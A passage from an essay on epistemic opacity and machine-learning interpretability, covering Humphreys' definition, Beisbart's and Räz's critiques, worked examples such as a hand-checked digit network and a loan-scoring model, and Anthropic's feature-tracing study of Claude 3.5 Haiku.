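# Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz on machine learning interpretability and Paul Humphreys' epistemic opacity

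## What did Paul Humphreys mean by epistemic opacity, and are neural networks opaque in his sense?

In the philosophy of science, a process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its relevant steps. Paul Humphreys introduced the term for computer simulations, which trace how a system such as the climate changes over time. Philosophers now also apply it to machine learning, where people often complain that the most successful models are "black boxes".

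Humphreys (1950–2022) taught philosophy at the University of Virginia from 1978 to 2021. The university's memorial page, *Paul Humphreys (2022)*, lists simulation, emergence, probabilistic causality and scientific explanation among his subjects. Claus Beisbart, a philosopher of science at the University of Bern, has criticised Humphreys' definition of opacity and proposed another. Tim Räz, who worked with Beisbart at Bern, writes about why deep learning succeeds and what would explain it. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) surveyed the philosophical work on interpretability, roughly the degree to which humans understand a machine learning model and its behaviour.

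### Machine learning and two kinds of understanding

In a traditional program, the programmer writes the rules that fix every output, whereas in machine learning the programmer writes only a procedure for learning. Most of this debate concerns supervised learning, which uses examples labeled with the right answers, such as photographs of skin labeled as cancer or no cancer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters until the model predicts the labels well. After that, the parameters usually stay fixed, and people use the model on unlabeled photographs.

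A deep neural network is a mathematical function built from many layers of simple units. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a parameter called a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer gives the prediction. The layers between input and output are called "hidden", though anyone with the model's file can print every number in them.

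Philosophers distinguish explanatory understanding, which is understanding why something is so, from objectual understanding, which is understanding a subject or thing as a whole. Someone with explanatory understanding of a model's diagnosis knows why the model gave it and, on many accounts, can also reason about similar cases, such as whether the diagnosis would have been the same if the mole were paler. Objectual understanding may involve answers to many kinds of question, and some philosophers think it doesn't require explanations. A dermatologist can understand melanoma rather well in this sense and still be unable to explain why a particular patient has it.

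### Humphreys' definition

Humphreys' definition is about knowledge and mentions neither kind of understanding. In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, he called the relation between the first and last states of many simulations opaque because people cannot directly inspect and verify most of the steps in between. Beisbart (2021) takes this passage as his starting point in *Opacity thought through*. Climate scientists, for example, choose the equations and the starting conditions, and the computer then does an enormous number of small calculations, most of which nobody has looked at, to produce a figure for sea level in 2100. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) still relies on the 2004 version to argue that simulations of the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way are opaque.

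Humphreys gave the full definition five years later, in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. A computation is therefore opaque only relative to a person and a time, and it can stop being opaque to that person when they learn more. Humphreys says only that what makes an element relevant depends on the kind of process. One reader of a mathematical proof may count a certain step as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to bother with. Beisbart later made this vagueness one of his main complaints.

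Many ordinary processes are opaque in this sense. Baking a cake, for example, is opaque to any guest who stayed out of the kitchen. Humphreys needed a stronger notion for his larger purposes, and in 2009 he added one: a process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements.

"Impossible" in Humphreys' definition doesn't mean logically impossible, since there is no contradiction in a being who follows ten billion multiplications. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, takes it to mean practically impossible, given a person's limited time, money and computing power. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, take it to mean impossible given finite time, space and mental capacity. The two readings can classify the same process differently. On Zednik's reading, a process might stop being essentially opaque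 to a person who gets more money or computing power. Since the definition appeals to the person's nature, limits of memory, speed and lifespan seem closer to what Humphreys meant.

Humphreys used these ideas to argue against Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had claimed that simulations raise hardly any new philosophical problems. He answered that philosophers of science had always studied knowledge that humans produce and possess, and that computational methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". Before the 1940s, he argued, theorists could not automate the path from theory to application in a way that put parts of it completely out of human reach. Now they can, and they face what he called the anthropocentric predicament, the question of how humans are to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. He confined himself to the "hybrid scenario", where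 people still work alongside the machines, although he found fully automated science more interesting.

Humphreys saw a parallel between simulations and large scientific collaborations, in which no one member understands all of the work, but he thought the source of the opacity was very different. In a collaboration, somebody can at least check each part, whereas no group of humans, however large, can in practice reproduce the steps of most simulations. He also allowed that the path from model to application would no longer be opaque if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now need a computer. The opacity therefore comes more from the method of calculation than from what scientists are calculating.

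### Steps that nobody can survey

Durán and Formanek try to define the relevant elements and what it takes to know one. They treat a computational process as a justification, an argument from premises to a result, so the relevant elements are the steps of the argument. A person may not know the steps because the machine produces and discards them too fast for her to access them, or because she cannot check them all even with every one on paper. On their version, a process is opaque to a person who does not have access to and cannot survey all the steps of the justification. A program that prints "hello world" is not opaque to someone who knows the processor's circuits, because she can justify each step of its execution.

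The notion of surveying comes from a dispute about the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with the help of a computer, which showed that more than 1,000 configurations each have a property called reducibility. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko called the proof unsurveyable because it is too long for a human to check by hand. According to Beisbart, Paul Teller objected that Appel and Haken did survey all the configurations, only with a computer's help. Most simulations are opaque if surveying has to be done without a computer, but this is no longer clear if the computer counts as an aid to the surveyor, like pencil and paper.

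Durán and Formanek call a justification surveyable if it has finite length and someone can check it in finite time. Taken literally, this excludes very little, since a check that takes a thousand years is also finite. But they add that the exact amount depends on the person, and if the limit is a human working life, the definition excludes checks that no one person could finish. They argue that a scientist can still be justified in believing a simulation's result when the process that produced it is reliable, even if she cannot survey that process.

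### Counting the steps in a neural network

Beisbart and Räz discuss opacity in a single paragraph of their survey, where they apply the step-counting idea to both the training and the use of deep neural networks. Humans cannot follow, within reasonable time, the computations that train a network or those that lead from one input to one output. This is not true of all machine learning. A decision tree is a branching chart of simple questions, such as whether a tumour is wider than two centimetres, and if the tree is small, a person can follow both how the algorithm built it and how it arrives at a prediction.

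A network that recognises handwritten digits can serve as an illustration, though the example comes from none of these philosophers. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, then 100 hidden units, then 10 outputs, one per digit. With only one hidden layer, it barely counts as deep. It has 784 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 79,400 weights. Each hidden and output unit also adds one extra number to its sum, which brings the total to 79,510 parameters.

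One prediction uses every weight once, so it takes 79,400 multiplications. A person doing one multiplication a second without sleep would need about 22 hours. If the training set has 60,000 images, running each image through the network once takes about 4.8 billion multiplications, or some 150 years by hand. That estimate leaves out calculating how to change the weights, and training normally goes through the images many times.

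No human could follow this toy network's training, but a person could check one of its predictions in a few days. If the individual calculations are the relevant elements, that prediction would not be opaque to her in Humphreys' sense. On that assumption, the claim that single predictions are opaque requires a larger network. With a billion weights, each used once, the same check would take more than thirty years, and many current models are far larger.

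By Monday she would know every step, but she would have very little explanatory understanding. She would know that the arithmetic is right and that these weights give this image its highest score for "7", but not which feature of the drawing mattered, such as the crossbar or the slant, or what any one hidden unit contributes. To find out what the network would do with a slightly shorter stroke, she would probably have to start multiplying again. She would also have to take the weights as given, because the reasons for their values lie in the training, the part that takes 150 years. Beisbart and Räz describe computer scientists as being in much the same position, because they may know all the parameters of a network and still be unable to map the activity of its units onto features they recognise in the data. This kind of gap in the case of simulations led Beisbart to redefine opacity in terms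 of understanding as well as knowledge.

Training can be opaque even though the procedure is well understood. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) makes roughly the point that it may seem odd to call training opaque, since people do it deliberately and publish the code. Students in a first course often write their own version of backpropagation, the standard method for working out how a change in each weight would change the error. But running this short procedure takes a very long series of steps, and knowing the procedure does not tell anyone why a particular run ends where it does. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this "learning opacity" and separates it from the opacity of predictions. Researchers have had to explain effects they came across in training, such as "grokking", where a network starts to do well on new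 data long after it has fitted its training data.

Schliesser (2026) has since applied the idea to large language models in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, observing that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to a model's output in real time. One reader objected that he doesn't know how his refrigerator works either. Schliesser replied that opacity is relative to the responsible agent. This narrows Humphreys' definition, in which the agent can be anyone, but it makes the refrigerator a weak counterexample.

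### Representational opacity

Humphreys also had a separate notion of opacity, which applies to representations. He and Alvarado set it out in a 2017 article on big data. On their definition, which Beisbart quotes, a representation is opaque if it fails to show a system's states in a form that humans can scrutinise, analyse, interpret and understand, or if the rules for moving between those states fail in the same way. This kind of opacity has little to do with length. A national railway timetable is tedious to check, but it isn't opaque, because people can understand every line. Even a dozen numbers can be opaque if nobody can tell what they stand for.

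Beisbart and Räz report that Humphreys later argued that deep neural networks are opaque in this way because their representations are extensional, implicit and distributed.

"Extensional" is a term from logic, where the extension of an expression is the set of things it applies to. "Animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" may apply to the same animals and still differ in meaning. An extensional representation of sevens separates the sevens from the other digits without representing what makes something a seven.

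A representation is implicit if people need further inferences or transformations to find out what it refers to. This is harmless in itself, as with a coded message, but Humphreys sees a difficulty in that often "the methods for making the required inferences are unknown" (quoted in Ratti 2026, *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*).

"Distributed" contrasts with "local". In a typical scientific model, one variable stands for temperature and another for pressure, and a scientist can point to each. In a deep network, many units together represent one feature, and each unit helps to represent many features. Someone who searched the 100 hidden units for one that stands for the crossbar of the seven might well find none.

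Unknown methods can become known, so this opacity may be less permanent than the kind that comes from the large number of steps. Alvarado and Humphreys asked whether some of these representations are permanently unknowable, but didn't claim that they are.

Humphreys nonetheless worried that the computer's internal representations may pick out aspects of the world that humans cannot interpret. Humans build the hardware and choose the architecture, but the computer constructs the representations itself. Ratti takes this as an argument that machine learning pushes scientists out of the loop, and thinks it is overstated. In his main example, cancer genomics, a model that biologists cannot interpret does little to help them find the mechanism of a cancer, meaning its parts and how they act on one another. But they can use such a model to sort tumours into molecular classes without looking inside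 it, because they can compare its classes with clinical and laboratory measures. Ratti adds that people shape these systems throughout, for instance when they choose the data or decide how to weigh false positives against false negatives.

This seems right as a reply to the claim that scientists lose control altogether. It is a weaker reply to the narrower complaint, because scientists can choose the data without knowing what the hidden units represent, and Ratti grants that the loss is real for biologists who want explanations. He also expects the tools to shift biology towards prediction and classification and away from mechanisms, which is uncomfortably close to what worried Humphreys.

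## Why did Beisbart redefine opacity, and does his version fit machine learning?

Beisbart thought Humphreys had taken one reason why simulations are hard to understand and made it the definition of opacity. His own definition starts from the dictionary, where "opaque" means hard to see through or, figuratively, hard to understand. He wrote it for simulations in 2021 and turned to machine learning in 2026, but the two treatments don't quite match.

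### The trouble with "relevant elements"

There is no single natural way to divide a computation into elements. One run of a climate program can be counted as a single computation (solving the equations), a series of computations that each give the state of the climate at one moment, or an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Under Humphreys' definition, whether a process is opaque to a person depends on whether they know all its relevant elements, so the size of those elements matters a lot.

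Beisbart sees a dilemma here, because the simulation would not be opaque whether its elements are large or small. Large elements, such as the state of the model at one time, are clearly relevant, but a scientist can know them, since there are few of them and their outcomes appear in the output she studies. If the elements are single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Scientists use instruments without knowing every detail of how they work, and Humphreys had written that leaving out details can increase understanding. Defining relevance by each person's interests does not help either, because a simulation would then not be opaque to anyone who didn't care how it worked.

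The point about large elements seems weaker for big simulations. Beisbart mentions climate models that cover 400 years in steps of 30 minutes, or about seven million states. Nobody looks at them all, so Humphreys could choose fairly large elements and still have too many for anyone to know. The vagueness remains, though, and it also affects the word "know", because Humphreys doesn't say whether a person must know that an element exists, what it does, or whether its result is correct.

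Durán and Formanek count a simulation as opaque if nobody can check it by hand. Their version avoids the dilemma because checking the whole computation by hand is impossible however someone divides it into steps. It also defines knowing a step as checking that it is correct. But Beisbart objects that modellers have long known this problem as verification, so if opacity is nothing more, philosophers have mostly renamed it. Verification means showing that a program solves its equations correctly, whether or not they are the right equations for the real climate. Since nobody can verify a big program by hand, modellers run it on problems whose solutions they already know.

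He also objects more generally to putting the number of steps into the definition of opacity, even though it may well explain why simulations are hard to understand. Defining opacity by its cause would make sense if there were only one cause, but he thinks there are several.

### Susan checks everything

Beisbart imagines a super-scientist called Susan, who knows every relevant computation in a simulation and has checked that each is correct. She knows that a variable v is above 1 at some step, and that one step earlier v was above 0.8 and two other variables were above 0.1. These earlier values may be why v is now above 1, but she can know all the values without realising that. She may also be unable to tell what would have happened if one particular computation had gone wrong. Beisbart concludes that she knows a great deal but still lacks explanatory understanding.

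Susan is in much the same position as the person who multiplied out the digit network by hand, but with her superhuman ability to check billions of computations, she could presumably do billions more with the mistake put in and see what comes out. Beisbart answers that this takes a further ability, which checking alone does not give her. That is true, but then the case depends on how easily a person must be able to draw an inference to count as understanding.

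### The new definition

Beisbart defines a single application of a method, such as one run of a simulation, as opaque to the extent that average scientists in a default setting find it difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose. He considers a method opaque to the extent that its typical applications are.

In the default setting, the scientists have built the program, know its variables and equations and how it implements them, and have just run it for the first time. They are highly competent, so if they struggle, laypeople will too. Beisbart leaves out scientists who have run the program often enough to develop a much better sense of it. He uses "typical" to exclude special cases, such as a starting point so symmetrical that someone can solve the equations exactly. Difficulty comes in degrees, so opacity does too. People can call something opaque without qualification when its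 opacity exceeds the standard for the context.

Opacity in this sense is a method's tendency to resist knowledge and understanding. The guest who stayed out of the kitchen doesn't know how the cake was made, but nothing prevented her from finding out, so her ignorance doesn't make baking opaque. Beisbart also avoids defining opacity as the impossibility of knowing, since then nobody could ever overcome it. He calls his proposal an explication, a more exact replacement for a vague everyday concept that stays close enough to the original to serve the same purpose. His definition applies to any method that has outcomes, including experiments at particle accelerators.

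Alvarado, Humphreys' co-author on the article about representations, would probably object to the role of average scientists in Beisbart's definition. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (2021), he argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limits of the people involved, so those limits can't explain it. But the two may disagree less than it seems, because Beisbart's definition specifies who has the difficulty, and the source of that difficulty could still lie in the system.

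### Why 0.44 metres?

Beisbart's main example is HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office. In 2000 Gregory and Lowe reported that, in this model, the global average sea level rises by 0.44 metres from 1990 to 2100. Beisbart asks why the model gives that figure, which is a different question from why the real sea will rise.

Beisbart distinguishes three levels on which someone could explain the simulation's result. A physical explanation describes the wires and electrons in the computer, and a computational one describes the calculations. A representational explanation describes the model's own climate, in which an atmosphere and an ocean interact once per simulated day. The physical and computational explanations are too detailed for any human to know. For the representational one, a scientist needs to know the starting state, the equations, and that the program solves them well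 enough. She already knows the first two, and verification can often give her good reason to believe the third. She learns from the computer that all this leads to 0.44 metres. So knowing why is fairly easy, but the knowledge is rather thin, since it amounts to little more than "these equations, from this start, give 0.44".

Understanding why is much harder. Beisbart takes his account from the philosopher Alison Hills, who lists six abilities. A person who understands why something is so can follow an explanation, put it in her own words, infer the outcome from the explanation, and supply the explanation when given the outcome. She can also tell how the outcome would change if the facts in the explanation were slightly different, and what would explain a slightly different outcome.

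Climate scientists struggle with these inferences about similar cases. If they change how the model treats clouds, nobody can work out on paper what the new sea-level figure would be, because the equations have no exact solution that anyone can write down and an approximation takes too many steps. It is no easier to work backwards and say which change to the starting state or to how the model treats clouds would give 0.32 metres instead of 0.44.

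### Running it again

But climate scientists can change the program and run it again, and they often do. Gregory and Lowe compared two versions of the Hadley model. Collins and colleagues, whom Beisbart quotes, varied several of the model's parameters and found only small changes in global temperature and in how efficiently the ocean takes up heat. They wrote that the next stage would be to understand why. This example supports Beisbart's view, because these scientists had rerun the model and were still looking for the understanding he has in mind.

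Beisbart replies to the objection mostly by pointing to the computing time required. He cites a figure of about four hours of processor time to simulate one month with a low-resolution version of HadCM3. At that rate, the 110 years behind the sea-level figure would take some 220 days on a single processor. A scientist without the computer time cannot draw the inference at all, and one who has it must wait. He thinks this is enough for opacity, which requires only that the inference is difficult.

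The philosopher Johannes Lenhard has suggested that scientists learn how a model behaves by running the program many times and looking at visualisations of the output. Beisbart agrees that this helps. But it takes even more runs, and people mostly learn qualitative rules, such as that rainfall goes up with a certain parameter, when they often want numbers. They also learn only about the effects of changes within the model, and not, for instance, those of a hardware fault.

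Beisbart considers one further reply, that reruns shouldn't count because they treat the computer as part of the knower, who is supposed to be the human alone. He finds this plausible but leaves it open, since some philosophers, including Humphreys, have suggested that the proper knower today may be a human together with a machine.

Beisbart made these replies about simulations, and the following test on trained networks is not his. A laptop computes one of the digit network's predictions in far less than a second, so a researcher can darken each of the 784 pixels in turn, run the network each time and have all the results almost at once. She also gets exact scores for every digit, so she isn't limited to qualitative rules. Large language models need more computation, but rerunning one with a slightly different question usually takes seconds or minutes, not months. If opacity were mainly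 a matter of computer time, trained networks would be much less opaque than climate models.

The reply about limited range is stronger. Even if every pixel is either black or white, there are 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236, and 784 reruns teach the researcher very little about what happens when many pixels change together. She would have to retrain the network to find out whether it would still read this drawing as a seven if the training data had contained fewer slanted sevens. Retraining is quick for a toy network but very expensive for the largest models. She also reads each answer off the machine and can't work it out herself. So the question that Beisbart left open matters more here than it did for simulations. The network is still opaque to a human alone, but a laptop removes much of that opacity, at least for small changes to the input.

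Networks also differ from climate models in the part that Beisbart found easy, knowing why an outcome occurred. His *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes networks that Weyn and colleagues trained to forecast the weather. The researchers used almost no scientific knowledge about the weather to build them, yet the networks' forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a state-of-the-art conventional model. In an ordinary network of this kind, scientists interpret little besides the inputs and outputs, such as the temperature two metres above the ground. A HadCM3 modeller can explain an outcome through the model's atmosphere and ocean, but for the network's forecast she has only the calculations, and there are too many of them to know. Even knowing why is therefore hard for networks, which makes them more opaque in this respect than simulations on the 2021 definition.

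### Symptoms and diagnosis

*In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart 2026) begins with complaints about opacity from working scientists and from writers who comment on machine learning. Beisbart finds that these complaints describe difficulties in achieving particular things, such as accurately predicting a model's outcomes. He compares them to the symptoms of a disease and asks whether opacity in Humphreys' sense is a good diagnosis.

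Beisbart argues that some forms of machine learning are opaque in Humphreys' sense, and that this is one cause of the difficulties. Another is that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models. Scientists had such a description of the climate model HadCM3 because they built it from atmosphere and ocean components. With a neural network, researchers have to look for one after training, and there may not be one.

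Beisbart sees two ways to clarify the word "opacity". People can use it as an umbrella term for all these difficulties or reserve it for one problem that is a crucial reason for them.

Beisbart's 2021 definition differs slightly from both options. Like the umbrella use, it treated opacity as a difficulty, but only the difficulty of knowing and understanding why an outcome arose. The umbrella use also covers difficulty in predicting a model's outputs, which is a separate problem because someone might predict them quite well and still not understand why they arise. The other option, reserving the word for a cause, is close to the strategy Beisbart criticised Humphreys for in 2021, when he argued that such a definition is too narrow because opacity has several causes. In 2026 he still thinks there are several causes, but he now counts this as a legitimate way to use the word.

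However people define opacity, it seems worth distinguishing its causes, because they call for different remedies. A smaller model should help if the difficulty is too many steps, but it may be just as puzzling if the difficulty is a missing description. The philosopher of science Florian Boge gives some support to this second possibility in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*. He writes that even in rather small networks that people could inspect, it is not clear at first what individual units contribute or how the whole network arrives at its prediction.

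### What has the network learned?

Boge has argued since 2022 that opacity in neural networks has two dimensions. The first concerns how a system works and how its output comes about. Boge cites Beisbart here and thinks that networks and complex simulations share this problem. The second concerns *what* a network has learned, meaning which information it extracts from the data. This is often unclear, and he finds this dimension only in AI.

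Boge's example comes from particle physics. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2018) trained a network to sort data from particle collisions according to whether they came from known particles or new ones. Physicists make this distinction using quantities such as the masses of particles that appear briefly in a chain of decays. When the researchers statistically removed this information from the data, the network failed. He takes this to indicate that the network had discovered the quantities on its own.

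The experiment shows that the network depended on information about the masses, but it is weaker evidence that anything inside the network corresponds to mass as physicists think of it. The experiment also worked because the physicists already had a candidate quantity to test. If a network relied on a quantity no human had thought of, nobody would know what to remove.

This may not be a separate kind of opacity on Beisbart's 2021 definition. If the network classifies a collision as "new" because of a certain mass, someone who doesn't know that is missing part of the explanation for the outcome. The fact about the mass would also be an example of the higher-level descriptions that Beisbart says researchers lack. But Boge is right that simulations hardly raise this question, since the modellers themselves put in the masses, clouds and oceans.

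### Looking for the missing descriptions

If missing descriptions are one cause of opacity, finding some should make a model less opaque. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to do this for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). To get around distributed representations of the kind Humphreys described, they trained a substitute for part of the model, with 30 million "features" in place of the original units. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something people recognize, such as Texas or a rhyme. The researchers labeled features by looking at the texts that activate them, then traced how the features affect one another as the model produces an answer.

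In one case they had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly produced "Austin". They found features for Dallas that activated features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to "Austin". They had found this in the substitute, so they then tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model produced other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, it produced "Sacramento".

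A researcher with this description can infer how changing an intermediate step will change the answer, and can say which step to change to get "Sacramento". This comes close to the abilities that Hills describes. Knowing every weight would not have made these inferences easy, so the case fits Beisbart's diagnosis well.

However, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present are the successes. Even in those cases, they write that they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The substitute model reproduces the original imperfectly, and they fill the gaps with correction terms that nobody can interpret. They also take as given the part of the model that moves information between words, and don't explain why it moves the information it does.

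Humphreys' diagnosis that there are too many steps applies at this level too. The researchers had to remove most of the connections between features and group the remaining features by hand to get a diagram people could easily read. So a description can use only human concepts and still be too long to follow.

More recent work has not removed the problem. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey this field and describe an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, which may widen as models grow. One weakness they list is that sparse autoencoders, a related tool for finding features, can find different features depending on the random numbers from which their training starts. If two researchers can apply the same tool to the same model and get different features, it is hard to tell whether either has found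 the description that Beisbart thinks is missing.

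## What does a demand for interpretability ask of a model?

Suppose a bank uses a deep neural network to score loan applications, and Maria's score is too low for a loan. She wants to know what counted against her and whether it was a good reason. The network's developer has noticed that it scores self-employed people erratically and wants to know what to change inside it. The regulator wants to know whether the network treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk. All three might say they want the model to be interpretable.

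Opacity in Beisbart's 2021 sense covers only part of this, because it is about how easily scientists can understand why an outcome arose. A scoring formula that any statistician can follow has little opacity, but Maria may still not understand it. And even if nobody understands why any single score came out as it did, the regulator can answer a good part of Maria's question by taking ten thousand applications, changing only the birthplace and seeing whether the scores change.

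Beisbart and Räz set aside moral questions about interpretability and give philosophers four tasks: to clarify what the word means, to explain why interpretability is valuable, to build frameworks that sort its kinds, and to work out what people can reasonably expect of it.

### Different people, different questions

Their survey includes Zednik's framework from *Solving the Black Box Problem*, which uses a loan-scoring system much like Maria's as its example. Zednik starts from Humphreys' definition of opacity and counts an element as relevant to a person if they can cite it to explain the system's output or another element. People in different roles have different things to explain, so different elements are relevant to them. This removes some of the vagueness that Beisbart complained about, since a person's role is easier to specify than their interests.

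Zednik sorts the questions using three levels that the vision researcher David Marr set out in 1982 for explaining systems that process information. At the computational level, people ask what the system does and why that suits its surroundings. At the algorithmic level, they ask how the system does it, and at the implementational level, they ask where in the hardware the steps happen.

A clerk who types in applications needs to know *what* the system does, such as which date format it accepts and which number it returns. A loan officer who reads a score of 0.794 needs to know that it means a fairly high financial risk. Zednik thinks that applicants and regulators mostly ask *why*, and that they should look for the answer in the features of the world that the scores track, such as incomes, rather than inside the machine. A developer asks *how*, and needs to know the variables that lead from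 the application to the score.

But Maria may still have a use for the inside of the network. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, sorts kinds of interpretability by what people want to explain and what they use to explain it. Either could be the training data, the function from inputs to outputs, the model that computes this function, or the procedure that trained it. Maria wants only her score explained, but the best explanation may draw on the weights or the training, in which case someone who can only submit applications and see the scores couldn't give it to her.

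The wording of her question also matters. If she asks which small change to her application would have got her the loan, she can get a short, useful answer, but she is taking the bank's model for granted. Räz points out that it may be more appropriate to ask whether the bank should use a different model, and a list of changes to her income and debts would not answer that question.

Beisbart and Räz accept that people care about different questions, which can make interpretability look subjective, but they say that whether someone has properly answered a given question is an objective matter. They are less sure that the frameworks philosophers have proposed will ever fit together.

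### Does anyone need the word?

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that the black box problem exists as people describe it. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a given technical property captures it. People often want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justified or non-discriminatory decisions, and she recommends discussing those ends directly where possible. The regulator's test with changed birthplaces follows this approach, since it checks for discrimination without interpreting the model.

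Beisbart and Räz find this too quick. They say interpretability may be valuable in itself, although they argue for this hesitantly. Understanding is often considered a goal of science, but scientists want to understand phenomena worth studying, and a bank's scoring network may not be one. They also suggest that interpretability may be a useful all-purpose means, like money, which people save before they know what they will spend it on. A developer who understands a model can deal with problems that nobody thought to test for. For example, someone who understood Maria's network might discover that it uses postcodes as a stand-in for birthplace, which the regulator's test would miss.

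The comparison with money has a weakness, because money is useful to almost anyone, whereas Beisbart and Räz themselves hold that interpretability comes in several kinds that suit different people. A diagram of the network's inner variables could be very useful to the developer and useless to Maria. So their reply seems strongest for people who must handle many unforeseen problems, and Krishnan's advice seems better for people with one well-defined aim.

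Maria herself may want a justification rather than scientific knowledge. The European Union's data protection regulation of 2016 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" by an algorithm. Beisbart and Räz think this right arguably concerns justification, because people want the reasons that justify a decision about them. A complete record of the network's arithmetic wouldn't contain those reasons. "Your debts are too high" might be such a reason, if people with debts like hers often fail to repay. But the bank can't honestly give that reason unless it knows that the debts lowered her score, so it has to explain the decision at least in part.

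Another argument for interpretability is that scientists must understand a model before they can use it to understand the world. The philosopher Emily Sullivan rejects this, and Beisbart and Räz have argued with her about it at length.

### Are networks already explainable?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, keep the word "interpretability" but narrow its meaning. They argue that neural networks are already explainable. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. When a hospital used it, its results matched expert assessments 90% of the time. To explain why the network put an image in a category, someone can list all its weights and connections and the numbers that encode the image, then deduce the output. This counts as an explanation on Carl Hempel's account, in which people explain an event by deducing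 it from laws and particular facts. They say much the same about three other accounts of explanation.

Their main argument is that a long deduction is still a deduction, so complexity can make an explanation harder to understand but can't stop it from being an explanation. They use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into a more understandable one, for instance by restricting it to a single patient. On this view, the person who multiplied out the digit network by hand has explained why it answered "7" and lacks only an interpretation.

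Beisbart and Räz call this distinction between explainability and interpretability rather stipulative. Computer scientists work hard to make models explainable, which would be odd if the models already were. These researchers want to understand a model and its behaviour, and do not seem to start with an explanation that they then want to interpret. Beisbart and Räz therefore treat explainability and interpretability as the same thing and explicate both in terms of understanding.

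Much of this dispute is about words, since both sides agree that understanding is what people lack. But Erasmus and colleagues hold that understanding something always requires having an explanation of it, while Beisbart and Räz allow that objectual understanding may not require one.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that the claim that opaque systems are scientifically explainable is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever produces the output, known or unknown, and false if it means that someone can always state a true explanation. Páez objects that a network's weights are not general, as Hempel required laws to be, but only a list of particular facts about one custom-made artefact. This seems a good objection to the Hempelian version of the claim.

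Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many different sets of weights can give equivalent models. This seems wrong for anyone who has the model's file, which contains the network's actual weights even though the training data may not determine a unique set. His objection applies better to Maria, since the bank is unlikely to show her the file.

Páez prefers the term "understandable AI", and he measures understanding by how successfully a person can use a system, for instance to work out what a different input would do. His view is fairly close to that of Beisbart and Räz, who cite an earlier proposal of his when they suggest that interpretability is about objectual understanding. They suggest this because objectual understanding includes answers to many types of question. That suits the developer, who has many questions about the network, better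 than it suits Maria, who could understand why the bank refused her and have no interest in the network as a whole. Beisbart and Räz offer this only as "one idea" and accept that there may be no unified picture of interpretability.

### True and too long, or short and false

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explanations of black-box models must be wrong, because a perfectly faithful explanation would be identical to the model. Beisbart and Räz turn this into a dilemma about factivity, the requirement that an explanation be true. A true explanation of a deep network is too complicated for anyone to use, and a simple one is false, so neither seems to help.

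They avoid this problem by requiring truth of explanations but not of understanding. People may have to wait for a true explanation of how deep networks work, and perhaps no human will ever produce one. In the meantime, they can gain some understanding from idealised models, which people simplify by deliberately making them inaccurate in some respects. The bank's developer might fit a short formula that roughly reproduces the network's scores for typical applicants. She needn't believe anything false, provided she knows where the formula is wrong.

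Some philosophers think that understanding is basically knowing an explanation, or coming close to it. Beisbart and Räz name Kareem Khalifa as one. These philosophers can't accept that explanations must be true while understanding can rest on falsehoods. They have to say either that both can do without truth, or that both require it and idealised models somehow meet the requirement.

The solution also creates a small difficulty for Beisbart and Räz's decision to treat explainability and interpretability as the same thing. If idealised models give people some understanding of a network, the network is to some degree explainable, even though nobody has an explanation of it. This is consistent, because they define explainability through understanding, but it is a reason to distinguish the two terms, as Erasmus and colleagues do.

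The dilemma seems less severe for single decisions. Rudin's argument is about explanations that reproduce the whole model, but an explanation of one decision, such as "with €5,000 less debt, Maria would have got the loan", can be both exactly true and short because it leaves nearly everything out. Räz agrees that not all facts are relevant to a given question, but warns that even the relevant ones may be too many to grasp.

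Rudin recommends using models that people can understand in the first place. Räz cites results suggesting that, despite the common worry that these models predict less well, they do about as well as black boxes on data in tables, such as banks' data about applicants. He concludes that people should prefer them in such cases.

### What makes a simple model easy to understand?

In *ML interpretability* (2024), Räz asks why some models are so much easier to understand than others. He considers only how well people can grasp the function a trained model computes, not whether the model is right about the world.

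His simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With invented numbers, a bank's linear model might be:

score = 10 + income − 2 × debt

Income and debt are in thousands of euros, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 40. Maria earns €40,000 and owes €10,000, so she scores 10 + 40 − 20 = 30. She would need €10,000 more income or €5,000 less debt.

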